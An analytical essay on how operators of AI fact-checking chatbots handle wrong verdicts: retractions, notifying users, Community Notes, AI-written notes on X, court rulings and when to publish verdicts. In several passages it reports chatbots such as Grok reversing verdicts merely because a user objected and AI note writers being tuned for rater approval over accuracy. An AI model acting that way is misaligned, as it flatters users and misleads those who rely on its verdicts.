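Whether a model retracted an answer depended largely on whether it internally treated the answer as correct. Yang and Jia trained a simple classifier to distinguish right answers from wrong ones using the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. On the models' own answers, the classifier was poor at identifying wrong ones but much better at predicting which ones the model would retract. Shifting the activations towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of all their answers, while shifting the activations towards "correct" made the models retract almost none.

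Extra training can make a model retract more of its wrong answers, but it can also make it retract more of its right ones. After Yang and Jia trained Llama on examples of right and wrong answers, it retracted 85% of its wrong answers to the first set of questions, but 22% of its retractions were of right answers. If half of the test answers were right, as the published figures suggest, Llama retracted about 24% of its right answers. At the same rates, a service that is right 90% of the time would retract 85 wrong answers and 213 right ones for every 1,000 it gave. Before the extra training, it would have retracted about 26 wrong answers and 25 right ones. An operator should therefore have someone check a model's retractions before publishing them.

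These models date from 2024, and the study left out reasoning models, which often correct themselves while working towards an answer. But those corrections happen before the user gets a verdict. A chatbot doesn't normally recheck past conversations for mistakes, so the operator has to arrange for that. One inexpensive method is to ask the model separate factual questions about its past verdicts and look for contradictions. This would catch errors like the one about Clinton, though nobody knows what share of wrong fact-checks are like it.

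Users also find errors, and often respond by arguing with the chatbot. After the December 2025 shooting at a Hanukkah event on Sydney's Bondi Beach, Grok said that a genuine scene from the attack showed a tropical cyclone. According to The Standard's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting*, Grok acknowledged where the footage came from only after another user pressed it to re-evaluate.

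The new answer was right, but the exchange does not show whether Grok changed its answer because of evidence or just because someone objected. A model that changes its answer after any objection will also withdraw correct verdicts. Someone who dislikes a fact-check could then keep objecting until the model reverses it, and share a screenshot of the reversal.

An operator can test for this by objecting to both right and wrong verdicts, sometimes with no reason, sometimes with a sound source and sometimes with an irrelevant one. A model that retracts based on evidence will change its wrong verdicts when given the sound source and keep its right ones whatever the objection. If it changes right and wrong verdicts equally often after a bare "that's wrong", its retractions are no evidence that the original verdicts were mistaken.

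Even a well-founded retraction in one conversation corrects only that conversation. The operator should treat a user's objection as a report of a possible error, check the claim, and then search its records for every answer about the same claim, however the question was phrased. Some of those answers will be right, and the people who got them don't need a retraction.

### Changing future answers

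Full Fact's 2026 trial shows that even this step can fail. When its reporters repeated their questions after publishing a fact-check, the chatbots made six of the trial's 39 major errors.

The chatbots corrected many of their mistakes. Every model that had called a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window real gave the right answer after the fact-check appeared, and Grok and one Gemini model cited Full Fact's articles when they corrected other errors. But two Gemini models still accepted a fake picture of Earth, made with AI and supposedly taken on the Artemis II mission, and Gemini 3.1 Pro continued to call genuine footage of a market fire AI-generated despite a published correction. Five of the six later errors were repeats. In the one new error, Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but denied that he was the mayor.

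Because chatbots' answers vary, one right answer after a correction is weak evidence that the error is fixed. An answer that cites the new fact-check is better evidence. An operator should repeat the question many times in different wordings. If 10% of answers are still wrong, there is a 96% chance that 30 independent attempts will include at least one wrong answer.

### Amending the old answers

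Deleting a wrong answer stops new people from reading it but leaves earlier readers with no explanation. CBS News reported that posts in which Grok praised Hitler disappeared from X, and that the chatbot later called one of them "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration". Those posts were not fact-checks, but deleting a wrong verdict would have the same drawback. Ted Cruz's post about the Boston protest footage also disappeared, and That's Nonsense found that he had issued no correction by the time it published. His followers could not learn from the deletion that the footage was genuine.

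The operator would do better to keep the old answer and put the correct verdict above it, with the date and the new evidence. In a private chat, the operator could add this to the original conversation. In a public thread, it should mark the wrong reply directly, because many people will never scroll down to a later correction.

Community Notes show how confusing an unexplained withdrawal can be. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) followed 43,782 notes that X had displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024. Of these, 13,202 (30.2%) later lost their "helpful" status and disappeared. Notes were more likely to disappear if they were on posts about politics or health, or on posts by influential users.

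A note can disappear even if it was right. Chuai and colleagues found that once a note appeared, raters who tended to disagree with its writer rated it more negatively, and that this contributed substantially to disappearances. Some of these negative ratings are organised. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted a baseless claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. The account that had posted the claim asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and the note lost its status after about a day. The magazine's researchers found at least twenty other such appeals by that channel and one other.

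A reader who saw one of these notes and later finds it missing cannot tell whether it was removed because its facts were wrong or because many people opposed it. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads can disappear and reappear for two weeks, after which their status locks. The lock limits the confusion but could also keep a wrong note in place. An AI service that withdraws a verdict should say whether it found an error, lost confidence in its evidence, or had some other reason.

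### Notifying the people who saw it

Platforms already notify some people when a post receives a note. X notifies anyone who liked, reposted or replied to the post, but only after the note has been visible for 24 hours, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts that receive a Community Note*. In July 2026, Musk announced that X would send these people a direct message instead, but he gave no date. Meta notifies some of the people who reposted a post, commented on it or requested a note.

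These systems leave out people who only read the post, who are usually the large majority. They are also slow. In Wack and Warren's sample, the median note appeared 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok about the post, so X's notification would typically come more than 31 hours after that question. But the delay gives raters time to reject a bad note before X tells people about it.

These notifications also do little to correct wrong "false" verdicts, because X does not display notes that confirm a true post. A note on a second post that repeats Grok's mistake could trigger notifications, but only for people who had interacted with that second post.

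A chatbot's operator could notify nearly everyone who received a wrong answer, whether or not they liked or shared anything, because it has records of which accounts received it. It would miss people who were not signed in and those whose records it had deleted. It would also have to protect users' privacy, since a notice about a medical question could reveal private information to anyone who sees the user's phone.

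Sending a notice does not ensure that people read it. If an operator notifies 95% of the people affected and a fifth of those notified read the notice, the retraction reaches only 19% of the people affected. So the notice should put the correct verdict in the part that people see without opening it, unless the subject is sensitive.

### What reach is worth

Suppose 100,000 people read a wrong "false" verdict on a true headline. If it lowers belief by 12.75 points, as ChatGPT's wrong verdicts did in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, 12,750 people who would have believed the headline now do not. If a retraction reaches a share *r* of the readers and undoes a share *u* of the effect in those it reaches, it restores

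12,750 × *r* × *u*

believers.

| Share of readers reached | Share of the effect undone | Believers restored | Believers still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Half | 1,275 | 11,475 |
| 20% | All | 2,550 | 10,200 |
| 90% | Half | About 5,740 | About 7,010 |
| 90% | All | 11,475 | 1,275 |

A perfectly worded retraction that reaches 20% of readers wins back fewer than half as many believers as a mediocre one that reaches 90%. Updating the model without telling earlier readers reaches only the few who ask again, so *r* is close to zero.

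The calculation assumes that the 100,000 are different people, that each sees the verdict once, and that they respond on average like the participants in the experiment. It also assumes that nobody learns the truth elsewhere and that readers the retraction reaches are as likely to have been misled as the rest. The last assumption could easily be wrong. If people who read correction notices tend to be careful and were only half as likely to accept the verdict, the first row's 1,275 falls to about 640.

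Experiments in which people saw a retraction suggest a range of effects that includes undoing half the damage, but assuming that a retraction undoes all of it is optimistic. A reach of 20% may also be optimistic if the operator relies on a note under a post. CCDH (2024), a group that campaigns against online hate, found that misleading posts received 13 times as many views as their Community Notes. If a retraction reached one reader in 13 and undid half the effect, it would restore about 490 of the 12,750 believers. This estimate is rough because one person can account for several views, and some people who saw a note may have first seen the post with the note already attached.

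### Correcting the copies

An operator can notify most of its own users and still miss most of the people who saw a wrong verdict, because others may have seen copies. Suppose 100,000 users saw the verdict, and screenshots carried it to another 300,000 people whom the operator can't identify. A notice that reaches 90% of the users reaches only 22.5% of everyone who saw the verdict.

The operator can search for posts and articles that repeat the verdict, starting with the most widely read, and ask the people who wrote them to correct them. It could also ask its own users to help. The News Co/Lab at Arizona State University built a tool called Correx that sends corrections to people who share a lot of news, in the hope that they will share the corrections too. News Co/Lab's *The Corrections Dilemma* says the idea is to send corrections down the same social pathways as the original mistakes,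 but gives no results.

Platforms can reach copies that an outside operator cannot. Meta shows a note on both the original post and its reshares. If enough raters agree, it also adds the note to identical or nearly identical posts in the same app. X or Meta could use similar matching to find screenshots of a chatbot's wrong answer, though a cropped screenshot or a paraphrase would be harder to recognise.

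A public log would help people whom no notice reaches, including journalists and developers of other models. Existing logs only partly meet this need. Meta's *Helpful Community Notes* shows only about 50 notes from the past 24 hours to people who haven't logged in. It lists notes that raters currently find helpful, so it doesn't record which notes turned out to be wrong.

Outsiders also keep records of AI failures. *Grok AI Spreads Misinformation About Bondi Beach Terror Attack* (2025), an entry in an incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes the episode in general terms. That helps track how often such failures happen, but it doesn't tell people whether a particular Bondi clip is genuine.

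An AI operator should keep a permanent log entry for each wrong verdict, giving the claim, the correct verdict, the evidence and the period during which the model gave the wrong answer. Each entry should begin with the correct verdict, because another chatbot may retrieve the page and use only part of it. The operator should then ask other popular chatbots the original question and check whether any still repeat the error.

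### The cost in trust

A provider that does all this will draw attention to its mistakes. Freitag, Gochee and colleagues measured how much this harms a news organisation in *The Corrections Dilemma*. They showed 2,862 US participants a mock Twitter feed in which the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) tweeted that a man had left Toronto to become an executioner for the Islamic State. The CBC and the *New York Times* had both published versions of his story and later retracted them.

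A second feed then showed the CBC retracting the story, a third party questioning it, both messages, or neither. The researchers measured the accuracy of people's beliefs and their trust in the CBC on scales from 1 to 4. The table compares each group with people who saw neither message.

| What people saw | Change in belief accuracy | Change in trust in the CBC |
|---|---|---|
| CBC's retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
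| Third party's questions | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Both, CBC first | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Both, third party first | +0.57 | −0.14 |

The retraction greatly reduced belief in the claim and slightly reduced trust. Without any correction, 63.3% of people thought the claim was accurate, compared with 53.2% after the third party's questions and 19.0% after the retraction. Measured in standard deviations, the gain in accuracy was more than seven times the loss of trust.

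The retraction's advantage over the third party's statement is partly due to wording. The CBC admitted that its reporting "fell short of our standards", while the third party only asked why the CBC had relied on an unreliable source. The experiment also used a single story from an outlet many Americans don't know well, and the researchers did not measure trust again later.

Brendan Nyhan, who led the research, told the News Co/Lab that an outlet gains little by keeping quiet, because if others expose the error, "you're going to take the hit anyway". The table only partly supports this, because when a third party had questioned the story, the CBC's own retraction lowered trust by another 0.08 to 0.11 points, about as much as a retraction did on its own. An outlet that cares only about its reputation would still do best to say nothing, even after someone else has questioned the story.

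AI providers have an even stronger incentive to stay silent, because outsiders seldom see private chatbot answers and so can rarely expose errors in them. A provider can fix the model without telling the people it misled, and so keep their trust.

That incentive is a poor guide to what the provider should do. The expected loss of trust is small, 0.11 points on a scale with a range of three, while people who never learn of the error may go on believing it. Some loss of trust may be useful, because a retraction gives users some of the kind of feedback from which people in Jones and colleagues' experiments learned to distrust a bad assistant. But users can't learn from a retraction how often the tool is right, so the provider should publish the tool's error rate too. Otherwise people might start to ignore its correct verdicts.

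The downside could grow if people receive many retractions, which the CBC experiment did not test. If a tool gives wrong verdicts 2% of the time, someone who asks it 100 questions a year would get about two notices, which seems tolerable. They would get many more if the provider also sent a notice for every wrong date or misspelled name. The provider could instead mark those errors in the old answer and send notices only for wrong verdicts.

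A chatbot may also keep more trust by correcting itself before others do. PulseAugur's *Social chatbots should self-correct errors to maintain user trust, study finds* summarises research in which chatbots that corrected their own mistakes kept more credibility than those corrected by an outside source. The CBC, however, lost slightly more trust after its own retraction than after a third party's questions, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. PulseAugur's summary gives no effect sizes, so a provider should test self-correction on its own users before relying on it.

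The law may also give providers a financial reason to issue retractions. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Google had argued that users can check the summaries themselves and know not to trust AI blindly, but the court rejected both defences. If other courts agree, a provider that knows a verdict was wrong and doesn't tell the people it misled could face claims for the resulting harm. But its lawyers may still advise against a public retraction, because the admission could help someone suing over the original answer.

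## Deciding whether and how to publish AI verdicts

An operator that can't count on recalling a wrong verdict has to be more careful about which verdicts it publishes. It has six choices, and should make them separately for each kind of claim, because a tool that is excellent at checking claims about vaccines may be poor at checking war footage.

### Whether to answer at all

Suppose a tool is right about a share *a* of some kind of claim, and one wrong verdict does *k* times as much harm as one right verdict does good. Answering does more good than harm when

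*a* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

If a wrong verdict does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the tool has to be right more than 75% of the time to help on balance. If it does nine times as much, the threshold is 90%. An audit can estimate the tool's accuracy, *a*, but the operator has to judge the ratio of harm to good, *k*, which should be higher when a mistake could get someone hurt or a retraction is unlikely to reach the people misled.

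Breaking news tends to raise *k* and lower *a*. People want an answer immediately and often have nowhere else to get one, but the facts may not be online yet. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a program that drafts Community Notes about US election rumours. State and local government websites often block automated visits, so the program has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat what an official has said. On election day, those officials are busy running the vote. Some rumours also turn out to be true, so the program can't assume that a familiar-sounding one is false.

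An operator can also postpone its answer. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Writer, X's own system for drafting notes. If it first processes a post within 45 minutes of publication, it can try again 45 minutes later. After one hour and again after three, it also reconsiders notes that raters have not approved. A chatbot could likewise tell a user that it is too early to say, then send a message once it has an answer.

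Other operators could copy the Community Writer's check for pictures. If a draft note says a picture comes from an earlier event, the source it links to must show exactly the same picture. A model compares screenshots of the post and the source, and if the first comparison fails, three more must all succeed. A check like this should have stopped the draft note that dated the Boston protest footage to 2017, since none of its three links supported the date. The check helps less with AI-generated pictures, which may have no original to find.

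### A verdict or only the evidence

A verdict is quick to read, and few people open links. But people follow wrong verdicts too. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, an explained verdict had to be right about 70% of the time to serve readers as well as the evidence alone. Showing arguments for both sides is a poor compromise because it weakens the effect of right verdicts as well as wrong ones.

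The operator could therefore give verdicts on the kinds of claim where its audit shows high accuracy, and only evidence on the rest. For a new photograph, the evidence might be the oldest copy the tool has found and any statement from officials at the scene. The tool still chooses which evidence to show, so it can mislead people without giving a verdict. An audit should include these evidence-only answers too.

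### How to show uncertainty

A tool that drafts notes can stay silent when it is unsure. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested one such tool on X. The tool wrote no note for 6.9% of posts because it lacked evidence, and none for another 29.0% because people were unlikely to find the post misleading. A chatbot, however, has to tell the user something, and DeVerna and colleagues' results suggest that a badly worded hedge can make a false story more believable.

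The safest answer probably states what the tool searched for, when it searched, and what would settle the question. For example, "No news agency had published this picture by 2:10 p.m." gives readers a usable fact and helps them tell when the answer is out of date.

### Approval by an editor

An editor can accept or reject each AI verdict before anyone else sees it, but people are not very good at telling right AI answers from wrong ones. Alternatively, a person and an AI can judge each case separately, and a second person can decide when they disagree. Berger and colleagues simulated this second arrangement with judgments from their ten datasets and found that it was 4.45 points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

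Separate judgments did 10.4 points better than advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points worse when it was wrong. They therefore do better overall only if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. Most tools should exceed that rate on ordinary claims, but perhaps not on an hour-old photograph.

An operator that mainly wants to avoid wrong verdicts could publish a verdict only when the person and the AI agree. Suppose the person is right about 80% of true-or-false claims, the AI is right about 90%, and their errors are independent. They agree on 74% of claims, and only 2.7% of those verdicts are wrong, compared with 10% for the AI alone. The other 26% of claims get no verdict. The improvement would be smaller if both relied on the same mistaken news report.

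Editors are also expensive. At ten minutes each, the roughly 8,100 fact-check requests that Grok received daily in early 2026 would take 1,350 hours a day, or about 170 people working eight-hour days. The operator could reduce the work by having editors check each claim only once and start with the claims people ask about most.

### Approval by a crowd

X leaves approval to volunteers. In the pilot version of Community Notes, it displayed the notes with the most "helpful" ratings, but according to Mohammadi et al. (2026), contributors tended to favour notes from their own political side. X then switched to a rule that looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Its algorithm tries to explain every rating with this formula:

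rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

X's algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings. If only one side likes a note, the raters' viewpoints explain the good ratings, and the note's helpfulness score stays low. The score rises when both sides like the note, because viewpoint can't explain those ratings. X displays the note once its score passes a threshold.

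The algorithm also pulls scores towards zero, especially for notes with few ratings. If this pull had the same weight as ten ratings, for example, a note with 22 ratings would keep 69% of its score and one with 51 would keep 84%. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to appear.

Li and Bakker tested how well AI-written notes do under this rule. From November 2025 through January 2026, their system used Grok to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to write 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. In the table, "critics" are raters who called a note "not helpful" or only "somewhat helpful".

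| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Notes that X displayed | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Notes that raters rejected as not helpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Average helpfulness score from people who rated every note on the post | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Critics who said the note was not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Critics who said the note was incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |

Raters seem to have had a real but modest preference for the AI's notes over human ones. On a scale from 0 ("not helpful") to 1 ("helpful"), politically neutral raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher. The difference was about as large among left-leaning raters, but the published estimates imply that it was only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71.0% of the time, rated the AI's higher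 15.8% of the time and the human's higher 13.2% of the time.

X still displayed a smaller share of the AI's notes than of the human notes, probably because the AI's arrived later. AI writers had access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored higher, and slightly more of them would have qualified for display, though that last difference could be due to chance.

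The AI did best on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. It also took some jokes and opinions literally and corrected them, which helps explain why so many critics said its notes were not needed.

### Why helpfulness is not accuracy

These ratings do not show that the AI's notes were more accurate. Li and Bakker did not report an independent check of the facts, and critics called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often. The AI's notes stood out for their sources and neutral language, which are good qualities in a correct note but would also make a wrong one more convincing.

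X's own system has the same weakness built into its training. According to Miller and colleagues, one of its writing models learned from what raters had found helpful, and another model discards drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve. A third deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three or four ratings. If raters tend to miss a certain kind of error, this process cannot reliably remove it.

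X also limits how many notes an AI writer can submit each day, based on raters' approval of its recent notes. A writer with a net approval rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, while one with 20% can submit 500. This discourages spam, but it also rewards avoiding subjects that raters won't agree on.

Accurate notes can go unpublished for lack of agreement. People claimed that officials had rigged the vote count against Spencer Pratt in Los Angeles, and the governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement disputed this. DiResta reports that both people and AI programs proposed notes, but none appeared.

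The notes that do appear seem accurate on at least one subject, Covid-19 vaccines. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about the vaccines to be accurate. Vaccines have been studied for decades, however, so this is weak evidence about the accuracy of notes on the day's news.

### What crowd approval costs

Crowd approval is slow. *Needs More Ratings* reports that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which notes reduced later reposts by 46%. If a post would otherwise get 1,000 reposts and a note with that effect appears after the first 800, the note prevents only about 92 of the remaining 200.

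Requiring crowd approval also means that X never displays a note on 91% of the posts for which somebody proposes one. In June 2026, the Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts. Its own filters removed about five in six, and raters approved roughly 3,600, or 1.5% of all drafts. Many of the rest were presumably unnecessary or poor, but nobody has counted how many were accurate and useful.

AI writers have increased the supply of notes. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes displayed each day rose 86% between September 2025, when AI writers started, and September 2026. People and AI programs cover somewhat different posts. In June, 42% of posts with a displayed note had no note proposed by a human, and 30% had none proposed by an AI.

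AI now writes most of the notes that X displays. Indicator put AI's share at about 11% in December 2025 and 18% in early January 2026. By mid-May, the tracker *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author* showed 53.6%, including notes that an AI started and people refined. In September, six AI accounts that X runs wrote 55% of all displayed notes, according to DiResta (2026) in *Briefing*. Other AI programs also wrote some, so AI's total share was higher.

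R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI wrote 7.4% of all proposed notes, displayed or not, between September 2025 and March 2026.

X's dominance weakens one argument for crowd approval, which is that no single company decides what needs correcting. Volunteers can still reject any note, but they mostly choose among notes that X's models have written.

### Public or private

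Outsiders can object to a public verdict and audit it without the operator's permission, but a public mistake also spreads further. With a private verdict, the operator knows whom to notify of a mistake but may never hear about it.

An operator could answer users privately at first and publish a verdict only after a second check. It could also publish a log of its private verdicts without the users' names or wording. The log would let outsiders find errors without showing every new answer to a large audience.

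### Records, and what the rules require after an error

For each verdict, the operator should save the question, the answer, the time, the model version and copies of the pages the model used. Without these records, the operator can't find everyone who received a wrong verdict or work out what caused the error. In the Munich case described below, the plaintiffs supplied emailed copies of the AI's answers as evidence. If such copies were fake or incomplete, an operator without its own records would have trouble showing it.

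No rule in the table requires an AI company to notify everyone who read a wrong verdict.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires after an error |
|---|---|---|
| German court orders on false statements | The company that lost the case | Stop repeating the statement, or risk a fine of up to €250,000 each time |
| US defamation law | Potentially any operator, but courts are still deciding how it applies | No fixed step, though ignoring a complaint may count against the operator |
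| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | The largest platforms and search engines | Nothing specific for a single error, but they must assess and reduce systemic risks |
| International Fact-Checking Network code | Fact-checkers that choose to sign it | Correct the error openly and try to ensure that users of the original see the correction |
| X's rules for AI note writers | Anyone who runs one | Accept a lower daily limit if raters reject too many notes |

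The first German case concerned a public reply in August 2025, in which Grok told an X user that Campact, a German campaigning organisation, got a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state funding, and xAI gave the court no evidence to the contrary. Hamburg's regional court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI (LG Hamburg, 2025). It held that a company is responsible for what its AI posts on the company's account, and that users would give Grok's claims particular weight because Grok describes them as based on facts.

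The Munich ruling involved Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Two related publishing companies complained that an overview had associated them with subscription scams. It had confused them with other businesses, and none of the pages it linked to made the connection. In its judgment of May 28, Munich's regional court treated the overview as Google's own statement (LG München I, 2026). Google therefore could not use EU law's protection for companies that merely host other people's content.

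The court rejected Google's defence that users know to check AI answers, reasoning that a false statement does not become lawful just because readers could disprove it with more research. It also noted that nothing in the overview indicated that it might be unreliable, so it is not certain how the court would treat an answer with a prominent warning.

The judgment suggests that an operator needs a complaints process that works. The publishers' lawyers emailed Google on February 2. Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form. They used the form, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. The court left open whether a company has to check an AI answer before anyone complains, but held that Google should have compared this answer with its sources once it knew of the complaint.

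The court also distinguished the overview from ordinary search results, which only link to or quote other people's pages. An operator that shows evidence without a verdict may therefore face less legal risk in Germany, as long as it doesn't summarise the evidence in its own words. The ruling is not final (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*), and Google said it would appeal.

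Both German orders require a company to stop repeating a statement, but neither requires the company to inform people who have already read the statement. The orders also protect the reputations of particular organisations. A chatbot that gives the wrong date for a video of a crowd, or the wrong answer about a vaccine, may mislead many people without giving anyone grounds for a similar case.

US law is less settled. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online platforms from liability for what their users say. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that it does not protect a company from liability for what its AI writes. In March 2026, a federal court in California allowed for that possibility in a case about advertisements made with Meta's AI tools. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter say platforms may lose Section 230's protection for such content if other courts follow.

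Even without Section 230, an operator may win. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a case over false statements by ChatGPT, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The court found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable reader would take the statements as fact, and that OpenAI's work to reduce errors showed it had not been negligent. A year later, a Munich court rejected Google's similar argument about users. In July 2026, a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to pursue a defamation case over statements by Google's Bard chatbot, according to Claims Journal (2026), but the decision did not establish that Google is liable.

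Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* suggests that US courts may ask whether a company failed to correct false output after someone reported it. This is a prediction, but it gives operators another reason to act on complaints.

The EU's broader Digital Services Act requires platforms such as X and search engines such as Google to assess whether their services endanger elections, public debate or public health, and to reduce those risks. A chatbot that repeatedly gave false voting deadlines on such a platform could fall under this duty. Under the EU's AI Act, organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that an AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

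Other ideas are still proposals. Schneier and Sanders argue that companies everywhere should be accountable for their AI summaries, as Google was in Munich. Notifying every recipient and keeping a public log of errors would also go beyond what these laws require. The fact-checkers' code comes closest, since signatories should try to reach the people who saw the original, but AI companies don't have to sign it.

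### Fast and wide, or slow and narrow

The best argument for answering widely is that most people who ask would otherwise get no check. X displayed a note on only 3.3% of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample. AI fact-checks also made people's beliefs more accurate on average in the survey experiment with Grok and Perplexity. A service that waits for certainty leaves many false posts unchallenged while people are reading them.

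A tool that helps on average can still do harm on some claims, and an operator could improve its results further by not giving verdicts on those.

The case for restraint is that everyone who asks the same model may get the same mistake within a minute, and a later retraction may reach only a few of them. The main objection is that withholding verdicts also harms people. Someone who gets no answer may go on believing a false post or ask a less reliable chatbot.

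That objection is strong for old claims with plenty of evidence, where refusing to answer prevents few errors. It is weaker for new claims, since a chatbot that guesses may be no better than the careless one the user would otherwise ask. An operator should therefore start with the kinds of claim on which it has audited its tool and add others as the evidence allows, because it can easily answer more questions later but can't easily recall a wrong answer.

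### A settled health claim

Suppose a user asks whether the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism. Large studies have found no link, so the tool should give a plain "false" verdict with links to the research. Hedging would mislead the user by suggesting that scientists are still undecided.

People ask this question constantly, so a medical expert can write or approve the answer in advance. Users then get an expert-approved answer without delay, and each answer costs very little. The operator can publish the verdict and have the expert review it on a fixed schedule.

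The main risk is that the tool will give this answer to a different question. MMR vaccines do slightly raise the risk of fever-related seizures in young children. If a parent asks about this risk and the tool gives its stock answer on vaccine myths, it will rate a true claim false. The operator should test the answer with many similar questions, including some about real side effects. If the operator finds a mistake, it should notify everyone who received the wrong answer, because some of them may be making a medical decision.

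### A photograph from a war, an hour old

Suppose a user asks whether a photograph shows a hospital that a missile hit this morning. If a wrong verdict does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the tool needs to be right more than 75% of the time. Grok fell short of that on the video of the wrecked airport in Tel Aviv. Before a Community Note appeared, 34% of its answers wrongly confirmed the damage, so at most 66% were right. One video from 2025 is thin evidence about today's tools, but an operator with no better audit should not give a verdict.

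The tool can still search for older copies of the picture. If it finds one in a news report from three years ago, the caption is false, and an editor can confirm that within minutes. The tool can then publish a "false" verdict with a link to the original.

If the search finds nothing, the picture may be genuine or a new fake. The tool should report what it searched and when, and state that the result does not show which it is. Reports that a missile hit the hospital do not show whether the picture is genuine either, as Grok's mistake about the White House dinner demonstrated.

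Crowd approval would probably take too long to help, so an editor should take over if many people ask about the same picture. Until then, the answers should stay private, and the tool should search again after 45 minutes and after a few hours. The operator should keep a list of everyone who asked, so it can tell them where the picture came from once someone has established that.
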